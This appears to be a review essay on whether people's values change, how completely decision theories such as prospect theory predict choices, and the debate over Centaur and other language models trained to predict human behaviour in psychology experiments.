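*Do Values Change After Major Life Events?* (Pop and David, 2026) pooled 35 studies, most of which measured people's values before and after an event. Conservation values changed by 0.94 standard deviations in studies of war and terrorism, by 0.32 in studies of education and by 0.22 in studies of emigration. But they also changed by 0.46 in studies of the passing of time alone. In all four groups of values, the change with time alone was about as large as the change with education, or larger.

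A before-and-after study of migrants therefore can't show that moving abroad changed their values. Pop and David also didn't predict which way values would change, and every average they report is positive, even for groups of values that are supposed to conflict. If the averages ignore whether a value rose or fell, chance differences alone would push them above zero.

Some effects of events on values fade. According to *Exploring shifts in values among urban Senegalese*, Finnish adolescents gave more importance to security after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but that importance soon returned to its earlier level.

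Lotteries provide much better evidence of cause, because chance decides who has the experience. In 1969 the American government drew birthdays at random to decide which young men to draft first for the Vietnam War. Robert Erikson and Laura Stoker reported in 2011 that men whose birthdays were drawn early became more opposed to the war and more liberal, and that some of these differences lasted for decades. In 2009 David Clingingsmith, Asim Khwaja and Michael Kremer compared Pakistanis who had won or lost a lottery for places on the pilgrimage to Mecca. Several months after returning, the winners were more accepting of other ethnic groups and Islamic sects, and more favourable to education for girls. The researchers credit contact with pilgrims from other countries, but the lottery assigned the whole journey, so the study can't separate the effect of that contact from the effects of the rest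 of the trip.

Some evidence suggests that taking on a new role changes people's values. In a 1956 study, Seymour Lieberman found that factory workers who became foremen grew more favourable to management, and that those who later lost the post tended to return to their old views. Management chose the foremen, so they may have differed from other workers to begin with, but that would not easily explain why the views of those who lost the post changed back.

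Research on whether social contact changes attitudes has a complicated history. In 2014 Michael LaCour and Donald Green reported that a short talk with a gay canvasser produced lasting support for same-sex marriage. The journal retracted the study the next year, after LaCour failed to produce the original data. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, who helped expose the problems, then ran their own experiment in Miami. A conversation of about ten minutes reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. It worked whether or not the canvasser was transgender, so contact with a member of the group was not necessary. The canvassers asked people to recall being judged for being different, which may have mattered more than whether the canvasser was transgender.

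People can also set out to acquire a value. The philosopher Agnes Callard calls this aspiration. One of her examples is a student who takes a music class hoping to come to love classical music. The student can't fully explain why the music is worth loving, because she doesn't love it yet. Pop and David found changes of about 0.5 standard deviations after deliberate attempts to alter people's values, but they had only a few samples, and researchers had designed the attempts. Whether aspiring to a value helps a person acquire it is largely untested. Someone who wants to care more about music may already be changing for other reasons, just as the French students on the waiting list ate less meat without making a pledge.

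These experiments show that experiences can change moral and political attitudes for months or years. However, none of them used Schwartz's questionnaires, and the evidence on basic values is still almost entirely correlational.

### Do people expect to change?

People seem to accept that they have changed but doubt that they will change much more. Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson called this the end of history illusion in 2013, after studying more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. In one study, people rated how important Schwartz's ten values were to them. The researchers then randomly assigned them to answer again either as they would have ten years earlier or as they expected to ten years later.

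The analysis compared, for instance, how much 30-year-olds expected to change by 40 with how much 40-year-olds thought they had changed since 30. At every age, people remembered more change than those ten years younger predicted. The gap narrowed with age but did not close. In another study, people would pay $129 on average to see their current favourite band in ten years, but only $80 to see the band that was their favourite ten years ago perform now.

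One weakness of the study by Quoidbach and colleagues is that it had no record of participants' values from ten years earlier and relied on their memories, which can get even the direction of a change wrong. *Stability and Change of Individual Differences in Ideal Partner Preferences* followed people for 13 years. They came to care more about a partner's status and resources but believed they had come to care less. Quoidbach and colleagues could check the size of remembered change only for personality. The personality change people remembered roughly matched what another study had measured over about ten years, while the change people predicted was smaller than the measured change.

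People may also predict no change because they don't know which way they will go. Suppose Nora is sure that her rating of security will move by one point over ten years, but thinks a rise and a fall equally likely. Her best single guess is today's rating, so predicting no change isn't a mistake, even though she will report a one-point change ten years later. *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change* avoids this problem by asking people directly how much they will change, on a scale from "not at all" to "very much". It also considers whether some people, at least the British, like to think they have already improved so much that little is left to improve.

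People who foresee no change may sometimes be right. The young adults in *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits* thought they had become more open and extraverted but did not expect to become more so. This broadly matches how these traits develop with age.

Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, avoided the problem of memory by asking about people in general. The 887 Americans they asked expected personality to change less over a lifetime than nearly everything else on a list that included health and income. Data from 166,971 people showed that personality changes about as much as many of those things, or more. This suggests that people do underestimate some kinds of change, but the study did not cover values.

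### Experiences that nobody can assess beforehand

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people sometimes can't know how a choice will change them, however carefully they think about it. Her 2014 book *Transformative Experience* is about experiences that teach people something they couldn't have learned any other way and also change what they care about. Her main example is having a first child.

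In standard decision theory, a person multiplies the subjective value of each possible outcome by its probability and chooses the option with the highest total. Much of the value of having a child lies in what it will be like to be that child's parent. Paul argues that people can't know this before becoming a parent, so they can't assign the values that the calculation requires. The experience may also change the values they would use to judge the result.

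The main reply, which Richard Pettigrew has developed in detail, is that people can treat their own future subjective value as one more uncertainty. Suppose that, of parents who used to be like Nora, 70% rate parenthood 10 points above being childless and 30% rate it 15 points below. The expected gain is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 = 2.5 points, so she has some reason to have a child even though she can't imagine what it would be like. Paul answers that someone who decides a matter like this from other people's averages is no longer deciding from her own point of view.

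The reply seems good enough when many similar people have already faced the choice and the only difficulty is imagining the experience. It works less well when the experience changes a person's values. Paul imagines someone whose friends have all become vampires and say that they love it. Their reports show that vampires enjoy being vampires, but the friends are judging by vampire standards, which the person deciding doesn't yet share. The parents' 10 points may have the same problem. If so, it is unclear whether Nora should decide by her present values or her future ones.

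We know little about how often parenthood has such a deep effect. Pop and David looked for studies of new parents but do not report an average effect for them, either because there were too few studies or because the effect was not statistically significant. Even if the average were zero, individual parents could still change a great deal in different directions.

### Building preference change into decision theory

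Decision theory has no rule for revising preferences that is as widely accepted as Bayes' rule is for revising beliefs. Bronk and Beckert (2022) complain in *The Instability of Preferences* that standard economics takes preferences as given and rarely examines where they come from.

Franz Dietrich and Christian List proposed a model in 2013 that partly fills this gap. Each option has a set of properties, but only some kinds of property count as reasons for a given person at a given time. The person also has a fixed ranking of sets of properties, and prefers option A to option B if

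A's properties that count rank above B's properties that count

Suppose sausage is tasty, cheap and made from an animal that suffered, while lentils are just cheap. Nora's fixed ranking, from best to worst, is

1. tasty and cheap
2. cheap
3. tasty, cheap and made from an animal that suffered

At first only taste and price count for her, so the model compares the first set with the second, and she prefers sausage. Later the animal's suffering also starts to count, which moves sausage into the third set, and she prefers lentils. She has learned no new facts and still ranks the three sets the same way. This change closely resembles moralization.

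The model has two main conditions. If the properties that count are the same for two options, a person must be indifferent between them. If a new property starts to count, the person's ranking of two options that both lack it must not change. Dietrich and List proved that, given some technical assumptions, a single fixed ranking can then account for all of the person's preferences before and after the change.

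These conditions make the model testable. When suffering starts to matter to Nora, she should still rank lentils and chickpeas as she did before, but she may well change her mind about leather shoes. A theory that treated each new preference as a separate event would not predict this pattern.

The model doesn't explain what makes a property start to count. Guilt, a persuasive professor or a new job could all have the same effect, and the model can't predict who will change or when. In its basic form, a property also either counts or doesn't. If Nora has always cared a little about pigs and slowly comes to care more, her ranking of the sets has to change, but the model keeps that ranking fixed.

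The fixed ranking resembles Stigler and Becker's fixed tastes, except that it ranks sets of properties instead of goods. It too can fit almost any change if researchers choose the properties afterwards. It has to cover considerations that don't yet matter to the person, including some they have never thought about. Chater would deny that anyone has such a ranking. If Paul is right, someone about to become a parent could not consult it even if it existed.

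## How much of human choice current theories account for

Many theories of choice, unlike Dietrich and List's model, make numerical predictions, so researchers can measure how much of people's behaviour each theory accounts for. Most of this work uses gambles with stated prizes and odds, which are easy to vary and to play for real money.

### The noise ceiling

People don't always answer the same question the same way, and this response noise limits how well any model can predict their choices. The limit is called the noise ceiling. In the earlier example, no model could correctly predict more than about 73 in a hundred of Nora's lunches.

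Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, proposed judging a theory by how far it gets from a naive guess towards this limit:

completeness = (error of a naive baseline − error of the theory) / (error of the baseline − lowest achievable error)

To adapt one of their examples, suppose a canteen wants to predict who will take the lentils from two facts: whether lentils are discounted and whether they are first on the counter. All four combinations are equally common. Nobody takes lentils when neither is true, and everybody does when both are. Under one theory, half the customers take lentils when only one is true. The error is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the customer's choice (1 for lentils, 0 for anything else), so a baseline that always predicts 50% has an error of 0.25.

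If the theory is right, its average error is 0.125, because it is 0 in two of the four situations and 0.25 in the other two. Nobody could do better with those two facts, so the theory is 100% complete. In a second canteen, a discount alone persuades 10% of customers and first place alone persuades 90%. The theory still predicts 50% for both, and its error is again 0.125. Predicting 10% and 90% would reduce the error to 0.045, so the theory's completeness here is (0.25 − 0.125)/(0.25 − 0.045), or 61%. A better theory could therefore reduce the error in the second canteen but not in the first.

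### Close to the ceiling in simple gambles

Fudenberg and his co-authors applied the measure to 8,906 answers from 179 students in Zurich. Each student stated the smallest certain payment they would prefer to each of 50 gambles with two possible outcomes. The researchers tested a version of prospect theory, developed by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses and distort the probabilities. With the parameters that best fit the students' answers, a 10% chance counts as 23% and a 90% chance as 73%.

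| Prediction for each gamble | Mean squared error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Its average payoff (baseline) | 103.81 | 0% |
| Prospect theory | 68.43 | 92% |
| The average of other answers to the same gamble | 65.58 | 100% |

No rule that uses only the prizes and odds can predict choices much better than the average of other answers does. Prospect theory, with four adjustable numbers, comes very close to this estimated ceiling.

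Completeness varied for other kinds of behaviour. A leading model of how people play an unfamiliar game was 97% complete for games in which one move clearly had the best average payoff against a random opponent, but 68% for two other sets of games. A model of how people try to imitate coin tosses was only 14% complete.

An error of 65.58 is the lowest achievable only if nothing is known about the individual students. It includes lasting differences between them as well as the noise in each student's responses. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019), an earlier version of the paper, sorted students into three groups by their answers to five gambles and made separate predictions for each group. The lowest achievable error fell to 55.45, though on a smaller set of answers. A theory can therefore be almost complete for the facts researchers recorded and still miss a good deal about the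 people.

A high score also means less if the theory could have fitted almost any behaviour. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) therefore reports completeness alongside a measure of how much behaviour a theory rules out. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, found that the formulas of prospect theory and two rivals rule out little by themselves. But prospect theory kept 66% of its completeness on the Zurich answers about gains when she took the parameters from earlier research, so most of its success there does not depend on fitting them to those answers.

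### Ten thousand pairs of gambles

Fifty gambles are a small sample of those a person could face. *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues, 2021) analysed choices between 9,831 pairs of gambles, over 30 times as many as in any earlier dataset. The wider collection, introduced in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019), holds more than 240,000 judgements.

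The researchers let neural networks find the best formula that each theory's assumptions allowed, instead of writing one down themselves. For example, a network restricted to expected utility theory could give each prize any subjective value but had to multiply it by the true probability. The table shows how often each network picked the gamble that most people chose, in pairs it was not trained on.

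| What the network allowed for | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Subjective value of prizes (expected utility theory) | 81.41% |
| Subjective value and distorted probabilities (prospect theory) | 82.33% |
| A mixture of these theories that varies with both gambles | 84.15% |
| Any use of all the information about both gambles | 84.81% |

None of 21 other well-known theories beat prospect theory. With as little data as earlier studies had, the networks tended to do worse than theories devised by people, and they overtook those theories only as the data grew. Peterson and colleagues suggest that psychologists may have kept their theories simple because they had too little data to support complicated ones. Later researchers have used Centaur, a language model, to extend the approach to many kinds of experiment.

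In expected utility theory and prospect theory, a gamble's subjective value doesn't depend on the alternative. Dropping this assumption improved predictions the most. The other gamble's prizes mattered a lot, but its probabilities added little. The mixture model has two curves for subjective value, one of which makes losses count for more than gains, and two for probability, one of which exaggerates small chances. It blends them differently for each pair of gambles, depending on things like the largest and smallest prizes. It predicts nearly as well as the unrestricted network, so the classic theories seem to be roughly right, but each for different choices.

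This fits the view that people construct preferences from the options in front of them, as the decoy experiments also suggest. But it doesn't rule out stable preferences, because a person could apply one fixed rule that takes both gambles into account.

If we treat the unrestricted network as the ceiling and a coin toss as the baseline, prospect theory is (82.33 − 50)/(84.81 − 50), or 93%, complete, much as in Zurich. By the same measure expected utility theory is 90% complete, but it was only 11% complete in the earlier version of the Zurich analysis. The two studies differ in several ways, but one reason for the gap is that completeness depends on the baseline, and a coin toss is much easier to beat than the Zurich baseline, which was a prediction based on each gamble's average payoff.

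### Does the result carry over?

Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, tested whether networks trained on these online choices could predict choices in Israeli laboratory experiments, and vice versa. A network trained on the online data had a mean squared error (multiplied by 100) of 1.30 on new online pairs and 1.94 on laboratory pairs. For a network trained on the laboratory data, the error rose from 0.53 on laboratory pairs to 2.77 on online pairs.

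The online choices were closer to an even split, even when one gamble was plainly better. Thomas and colleagues suspected that some participants were guessing. If 95% of careful people take the better gamble but a fifth of participants guess, the overall share taking it falls to 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 50 = 86%. When the researchers added guessing and other noise to the laboratory network, its error on the online choices fell from 2.77 to 1.53. They estimate that noise accounts for more than half of the difference between the datasets.

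This makes the finding about context less certain. Pairs with one clearly worse gamble were among those where the unrestricted network improved most on older theories. For these pairs, the mixture model uses a fixed probability that people take the worse gamble, which could reflect carelessness as easily as sensitivity to context.

Older theories have an advantage over flexible algorithms in predicting how people respond to gambles that the models were not fitted to. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, fitted models to some groups of people and used them to predict what other groups would accept in place of a gamble. They divided each model's error by the lowest error any of their models could reach for that group. The middle 90% of these ratios ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for a random forest, which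 is a flexible algorithm. The flexible algorithms predicted slightly better within most groups, but their largest errors on other groups were much larger than prospect theory's. When every group had faced the same gambles, there was hardly any difference between the two approaches, so the flexible algorithms had trouble with new gambles rather than new people.

### Biases as a good use of limited time and memory

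Prospect theory doesn't explain why people weight a 10% chance as if it were 23%. Resource-rational accounts are meant to answer questions like this. *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias* describes the approach as assuming that people reason as well as they can with limited abilities and incomplete information.

Anchoring is the tendency of estimates to stay too close to a starting number. *Pause before action* summarises a model by Falk Lieder and colleagues in which a person starts from that number and repeatedly considers small changes, accepting a change more readily if the new value seems more probable. In a simplified version, someone starts 40 points from the right answer. Each adjustment removes a fifth of the remaining error but takes time they value at 2 points of accuracy. The first adjustment gains 8 points, the seventh gains 2.1 and the eighth would gain 1.7,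 so they should stop after seven, still about 8 points off. If they valued their time twice as much, they should stop after four, about 16 points off.

The bias is then worth accepting for a quick answer, and it should grow when the penalty for taking time is higher. Lieder and colleagues tested this in 2018 by varying the penalties for time and errors separately. People adjusted less when the time penalty was higher, and more when the error penalty was higher.

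Limits on memory and imagination may explain other biases. Lieder, Thomas Griffiths and Ming Hsu argued in 2018 that someone who can picture only a few outcomes does best to include the extreme ones, because those matter most to the decision. This leads them to overestimate the chance of a disaster. That year Rahul Bhui and Samuel Gershman showed that comparing an amount with others from memory, as in decision by sampling, can make the best use of a limited ability to tell amounts apart.

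These accounts, together with the results for simple gambles, are the best evidence that cognitive science explains a good deal about choice. One principle explains several biases that psychologists used to list separately, and at least for anchoring it led to a new prediction that came true. The weakness of this approach is that researchers usually already know the bias when they choose which mental limits to assume.

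### What better data could fix

The success with gambles doesn't extend to people who change their minds, partly because of how researchers collect their data. Most experiments on choice last less than an hour. The dataset behind *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (2019) contains 694,500 decisions, 750 from each of 926 people, but a session took only about 45 minutes. Hardly anyone would make a change like becoming a vegetarian in that time. Almaatouq, Becker and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up experimental social, behavioral, and economic science*, call the standard way of running experiments "extremely limited". Collecting more decisions per session wouldn't help here, because researchers would need the same people to come back over months or years.

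A noise ceiling can also hide real change. The woman in an earlier example picked option A 90% of the time one week and, after changing her mind, 10% of the time the next. If a researcher ignores the date, the lowest achievable error seems to be 0.25, and a theory that always gives her an even chance of picking A reaches it. Compared with a baseline of "always A", which has an error of 0.5, that theory is 100% complete, although it misses her change of mind. If the researcher takes the date into account, the lowest achievable error falls to 0.09 and the theory is 61% complete.

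In *Dynamic computational phenotyping of human cognition* (2024), Schurr, Reznik and colleagues looked for hidden change of this kind by giving 90 people seven computer tasks every week for 12 weeks. They fitted a model to each person's responses each week and found that half the parameters had only poor to moderate stability. When they simulated people whose parameters never changed, the estimates were almost perfectly stable, which means the variation could not be explained by short or badly designed tasks.

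Practice and mood explained some of the variation. In one task, people had to press a key for some pictures and hold back for others. At first they tended to press when a reward was at stake and hold back when a punishment was, even when this was wrong, but they did so less with practice. But for four of the six parameters in that task, the largest source of variation was one the model could only treat as random. The study mainly shows that researchers can find structure in apparent noise if they measure people often enough, since getting better at a game is not a change of values.

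Totals can hide individual changes, as averages can in surveys of values. Fudenberg and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts how much a price cut will raise sales but not which customers will buy more.

### Different models for the same choices

Data often can't show which of several models is right. The two versions of the Zurich analysis are an accidental example. The earlier one left out the step that turns subjective value back into money, so it fitted a slightly different formula to the same answers. Its error was 67.38, against 68.43 for the later version. In the earlier version a 10% chance counts as 14%, and in the later one it counts as 23%. The larger figure is offset because subjective value rises more slowly than the prize in the later version. For a 10% chance of 100 francs and otherwise nothing, the earlier version predicts that people would accept about 15 francs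 and the later one about 16. Answers to gambles like this one therefore reveal little about how much people exaggerate small chances.

The number of mechanisms is just as uncertain. *How Many Mechanisms?* (2026) found strong signs of several mechanisms in one large dataset of repeated gambles and much weaker signs in an earlier dataset of the same design. For *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025), researchers trained a language model to predict choices from the large online dataset and collected the reasons it generated. The resulting list contains dozens of mechanisms, including a preference for immediate rewards, although the description of the gambles mentions no delay. According to a commentary on Peterson and colleagues' study, quoted by the NOMIS Foundation, psychologists have proposed dozens of competing theories and agree little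 about which is best.

New experiments can help if the models make different predictions. For example, *Weighting Bayesian information in human judgment under uncertainty* attributes anchoring to people giving too much weight to their initial beliefs and too little to the evidence. If these weights are fixed, time pressure should not affect anchoring, whereas in Lieder's model it should. But if the weights can change with time pressure, both accounts fit any result, and the theory has to become more specific before more data can help.

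### What needs better theory

A parameter estimated in one task often fails to predict behaviour in another. In *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022) gave 291 people aged 8 to 30 three learning tasks. People who chose erratically in one task tended to do so in the others, but their learning rate (how far they shifted an expectation after a surprise) in one task did not predict their learning rate in another.

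A sensible person will have different learning rates in different tasks, because people should learn slowly from random fluctuations and quickly when the situation has really changed. Collecting more data from one task would measure the learning rate in that task more precisely, but to predict the rate elsewhere, researchers need a theory of how it depends on the situation. The weight Nora gives to health might also be quite different when she chooses lunch and when she decides whether to cycle in the rain. A parameter's meaning also depends on the rest of the model, which, according to *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of mood*, makes estimates hard to compare between studies.

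The biggest gap is that these theories, like evidence accumulation models, take people's values as given. If the weight Nora gives to animal suffering rises from 0 to 0.3 in March, a researcher who records enough of her lunches could estimate the new weight precisely and tell which week it changed, but would still not know why.

Resource-rational accounts have the same gap. They can explain why someone indifferent to pigs never finds out how the animals live, but not why that person is indifferent. The unrestricted network of Peterson and colleagues cannot represent such a change either, because its only inputs are prizes and probabilities.

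Researchers could add a person's history to the inputs, and with enough data a flexible model might learn which experiences tend to come before a change. They would still need to test the model on people who had those experiences by chance, as in the draft lottery, because people who are already changing may seek out such experiences. A theory would have to specify in advance which experiences raise the weight on suffering, for whom and by how much. For example, it might predict that a semester with a persuasive professor raises the weight by 0.1 for students who already feel guilty about eating meat, and doesn't change it for those who don't.

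## Language models trained to predict human choices

Peterson and colleagues' network could predict only choices between gambles. Centaur, a language model, can predict what a participant will do next in almost any experiment that researchers can put into words. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) presented it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* as a step towards a single theory of the mind, but its critics think it leads away from one.

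### Building Centaur

A language model predicts the next word, or piece of a word, from the text before it. Binz and his co-authors started with Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available model from Meta with 70 billion adjustable numbers, or parameters. They turned the records of 160 psychology experiments into plain text by hand to create Psych-101, which contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. Each transcript covers one person's session, including the instructions, what the person saw, what they chose and what happened next. In one experiment, people decide whether to plant trees in two gardens. A line of the transcript gives the tree's leafiness, the key the person pressed and the points they won or missed.

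The researchers left Llama's own parameters unchanged and added small trainable parts called adapters. Many steps in a language model multiply an input X by a large table of numbers W, and an adapter adds a second product:

output = XW + α × XL₁L₂

L₁ is a table with only 8 columns, L₂ is a table with only 8 rows, and α sets how much they count. If W has 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, it holds 64 million numbers, while its adapter holds 128,000. Together, the adapters are 0.15% of Llama's size. The researchers adjusted them only to improve predictions of the human responses, not the rest of the text. Training took about five days on a single graphics processor.

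### New people, stories and tasks

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90% of the people in each experiment and tested it on the other 10%. For each choice, a model assigns a probability p to what the person did and scores −ln p. The average of these scores is the negative log-likelihood, and lower is better. A model that gives each of two options a probability of 0.5 scores 0.69. Even a perfect model would score above zero because people's responses are noisy. For example, a model that contained Nora's exact subjective values would score about 0.58 on her choices between sausage and lentils.

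| Test | Centaur | Llama without adapters | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

The experiments differ in difficulty and in the number of options, so only scores in the same row are comparable. In the first row, Centaur gave people's choices a geometric average probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for the cognitive models, which psychologists had designed for particular kinds of task. Centaur predicted choices better than these models in all but one experiment.

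The other rows show how Centaur did on experiments outside its training data. In the second row, people learned which of two magic carpets led to a reward. Psych-101 included this task only with spaceships. The third row is less impressive than it looks, because the cognitive model took its parameters from a task with two options and did little better than guessing among three options, which would score 1.10. Psych-101 also included similar tasks with more than three options. The last row, on logical reasoning, is the furthest from the training data, because the researchers deliberately excluded all studies of that kind. Centaur also did well on six further experiments, including moral dilemmas and economic games.

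It is easier to predict someone's next choice when their real earlier choices are available, so the researchers also had Centaur play whole experiments by itself, feeding its own choices back in. In a task with two slot machines, it averaged 54.1 points, against 52.8 for people, and tried uncertain options about as often as they did. In the spaceship task, its runs reproduced the mixture of strategies that people use, not just the average.

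### A readable rule for choosing products

Binz and colleagues argue that Centaur can help psychologists find better theories. Their example is an experiment in which people chose between two products. Four experts, some more reliable than others, had given each product a rating of 1 or 0.

The researchers first used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to generate explanations of the choices in words. One explanation was that people count the positive ratings and follow the most reliable expert only if the count is tied. This rule fitted the choices better than the three rules in the original study. It scored 181.7 on the Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit that adds a penalty for each adjustable number and is better when lower. Centaur scored 72.5, so the rule missed something predictable about the choices.

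To find out what, the researchers looked at the ten choices where Centaur's advantage was largest. In all of them, the person had picked the product with fewer positive ratings but a better one from a more reliable expert. They therefore replaced the either-or rule with a blend:

score = σ × (r₁ + r₂/2 + r₃/4 + r₄/8) + (1 − σ) × (r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + r₄)

Here r₁ is the most reliable expert's rating, r₄ is the least reliable expert's, and σ is how much a person favours the more reliable experts. Suppose only the most reliable expert likes product A, and only the two least reliable like product B. A scores 1 whatever σ is, while B scores 2 − 1.625σ. Someone with a σ above about 0.62 will tend to choose A, although the earlier rule always favours B. The blend is easy to read and scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur.

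This is a good use of Centaur, because the experiment had fewer than 100 participants, far too few to train a flexible model from scratch. The researchers' conclusion is less convincing. They say that people combine two shortcuts and do not follow a weighted sum. But the blend is a weighted sum, as rearranging it shows:

score = r₁ + (1 − σ/2) × r₂ + (1 − 3σ/4) × r₃ + (1 − 7σ/8) × r₄

It has the same form as the sum for Nora's lunches, with σ controlling how quickly the weights fall. The weighted sum that Binz and colleagues rejected used the same fixed weights for everyone, so the blend may have fit better because it lets people's weights differ. They also revised the rule after looking at some of the choices they then fitted it to, so it still needs a test on new people.

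### Does Centaur use the instructions?

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, suspected that Centaur was exploiting patterns in the data without understanding the tasks. They altered the text of the four tasks on which it had done best. One version deleted the instructions, and another replaced them with an order to answer J regardless of the rest of the text. The most extreme version kept only the person's key presses.

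Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or misleading, and on two of the four when it had only the key presses. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on superficial cues, such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate their responses. But it predicted significantly better on every task when it had the original text.

Telling Centaur to always answer J is a weaker test than it seems, because Centaur's task is to predict a particular person. If the transcript shows that person pressing other keys, answering J every time would be a mistake. Deleting the instructions is also a weak test, because a careful human reader could still work out the gardening game from the trees, choices and points. But nobody could work out a task from key presses alone, and with only those, Centaur still beat two models that psychologists had built to predict people's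 choices.

The cognitive models may have done worse than Centaur partly because Binz and colleagues gave each one a single set of parameters for everybody. Suppose half the people in a task press J 80% of the time and the other half press it 20% of the time. With no other clue, a model with one setting for everyone predicts 50% and scores 0.69, where lower is better. A program that just counts each person's earlier presses, without any theory of the task, soon predicts 80% or 20% and scores about 0.50. In the product experiment, the researchers fitted a simple formula to each person separately and it matched Centaur, although they scored it on the same choices they had fitted it to. Centaur's lead over the cognitive models may therefore exaggerate how much those models get wrong about the mind.

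### Superhuman memory

Bowers and colleagues (2025) object in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that Centaur has not faced severe tests, meaning tests it would probably fail if it did not work like a human mind. A model can predict thousands of choices well on average and still miss the effect that an experiment was designed to reveal.

Bowers and his colleagues also found that Centaur lacks basic human limits. According to a 2025 news story by Cathleen O'Grady in *Science*, it recalled up to 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, where people commonly manage about seven. In a reaction-time test, the researchers could prompt it to respond in 1 millisecond. A language model has the whole list of digits in its input, so it doesn't have to remember them as a person does, and training on human choices did not remove this advantage. This is a concern for anyone who uses Centaur to try out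 a new kind of experiment, because a wrong prediction may be much harder to spot than these failures.

Binz and colleagues ran one test that Centaur could have failed. In an earlier study, people had learned to predict the moves of human players in simple games, but struggled with an artificial player whose moves had similar statistics. Centaur showed the same pattern, predicting the human players with 64% accuracy and the artificial one with 35%. Binz told The New York Times (2025) that the model must have picked up something important about human cognition. A program that was equally good at finding patterns in any sequence would not have shown this difference. But Centaur was trained on human choices, so it could have learned what people usually do in such games without learning how they think.

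### Prediction without a mechanism

Bowers and his co-authors add that Centaur would explain nothing even if it behaved exactly like a person. An analogue clock and a digital clock can show the same time, but studying one won't reveal how the other works.

*Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument based on what a theory rules out. No serious theory of memory allows people to remember long lists better than short ones, or to recall things more easily as time passes. Orr and colleagues think Centaur could reproduce these patterns as readily as real ones. If so, its success with human data can't show why human memory works one way and not the other.

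Orr and his co-authors are less convincing when they complain that Centaur has 7,000 parameters for every choice in its data. Centaur's developers trained only the adapters, which have about ten parameters per choice, and the tests on new people rule out simple memorisation. The objection to translating experiments into text is stronger. In the go/no-go task, one type of experiment in Psych-101, people must quickly press a key for some signals and hold back for others. Centaur receives a written version of the task that nobody has given to human participants. We therefore don't know whether Centaur and people behave alike when they face the same task.

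In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) use the term "ascription fallacy" for explaining a machine's human-like output by the mechanisms that produce it in people. They gave five general-purpose language models information about the structure of the task that Centaur's developers had used with spaceships and magic carpets. Models could come close to Centaur's fit without any training on Psych-101, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison covered only 300 human decisions, so it could easily have missed a real difference. Still, it suggests that a good fit on this task doesn't require Centaur's training or a human mind.

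Centaur's developers call it a model and describe turning it into a theory as the next step, so their case does not depend on it being an explanation. They argue that good prediction is useful because it shows how much is left to explain. Without Centaur's score of 72.5 (lower is better), psychologists might have been satisfied with the rule that scored 181.7. That seems right, but the developers have shown it for only one small experiment. What explanation there is in that experiment comes from the formula, because a researcher can change an expert's weight in it and work out which choices should change.

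### Assistants predict people less well

Most researchers who use language models to imitate people use ordinary chat assistants rather than a specially trained model like Centaur. Developers make these assistants in two stages. They first train a base model, which continues text. They then make it helpful through post-training, often using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that human raters preferred.

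Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, compared base models with post-trained models on Psych-201, a successor to Psych-101 with 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people. Base models almost always predicted people better. On average, predictions were worse by 0.11 standard deviations after training to follow instructions, by 0.14 after training to reason step by step and by 0.07 after training to handle images. In the Qwen family, the decline from instruction training grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models kept getting better at predicting people.

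One likely reason is that developers train assistants to give correct answers, while people often give wrong ones. Reasoning tasks were among those with the largest losses, which fits this explanation. Assistants also tend to give less varied answers, which lowers their score when people's answers are noisy. But an assistant's top guess also matched people's answers less often than the base model's did, which reduced variety alone would not explain.

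These losses are small and matter mainly because they go against the natural assumption that a more capable assistant is also a better model of people.

Post-training can also improve predictions when it trains a model to match human choices. Centaur improved by 0.28 standard deviations (standard error 0.10) on Psych-201 tasks it had not been trained on. This is some evidence against the criticism that Centaur works only close to its training data, although its own developers led the test.

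### Personas and stand-ins

Researchers often try to make a model imitate someone by giving it a persona, a description of that person. To test this approach, Binz and colleagues put a short interview before each transcript, giving the participant's age, gender, nationality, education, diagnoses and questionnaire results when available. These details barely changed the predictions for individuals, with effects from −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations depending on the model. They also made little difference in studies of development, where age is known to affect behaviour.

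Age and education may still affect how people choose. The transcripts already included each person's earlier choices in the session, which may provide most of the information that their age would. The researchers also tested models that had not been trained to predict choices from personal details such as age, and Psych-201 would make that training possible.

Personas may be more useful for imitating groups. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) used data from 522 people who had rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10. Some saw the headlines alone, while others also saw an AI-generated label such as "unverified" or "accurate". The researchers described each participant to three language models and asked for the same ratings.

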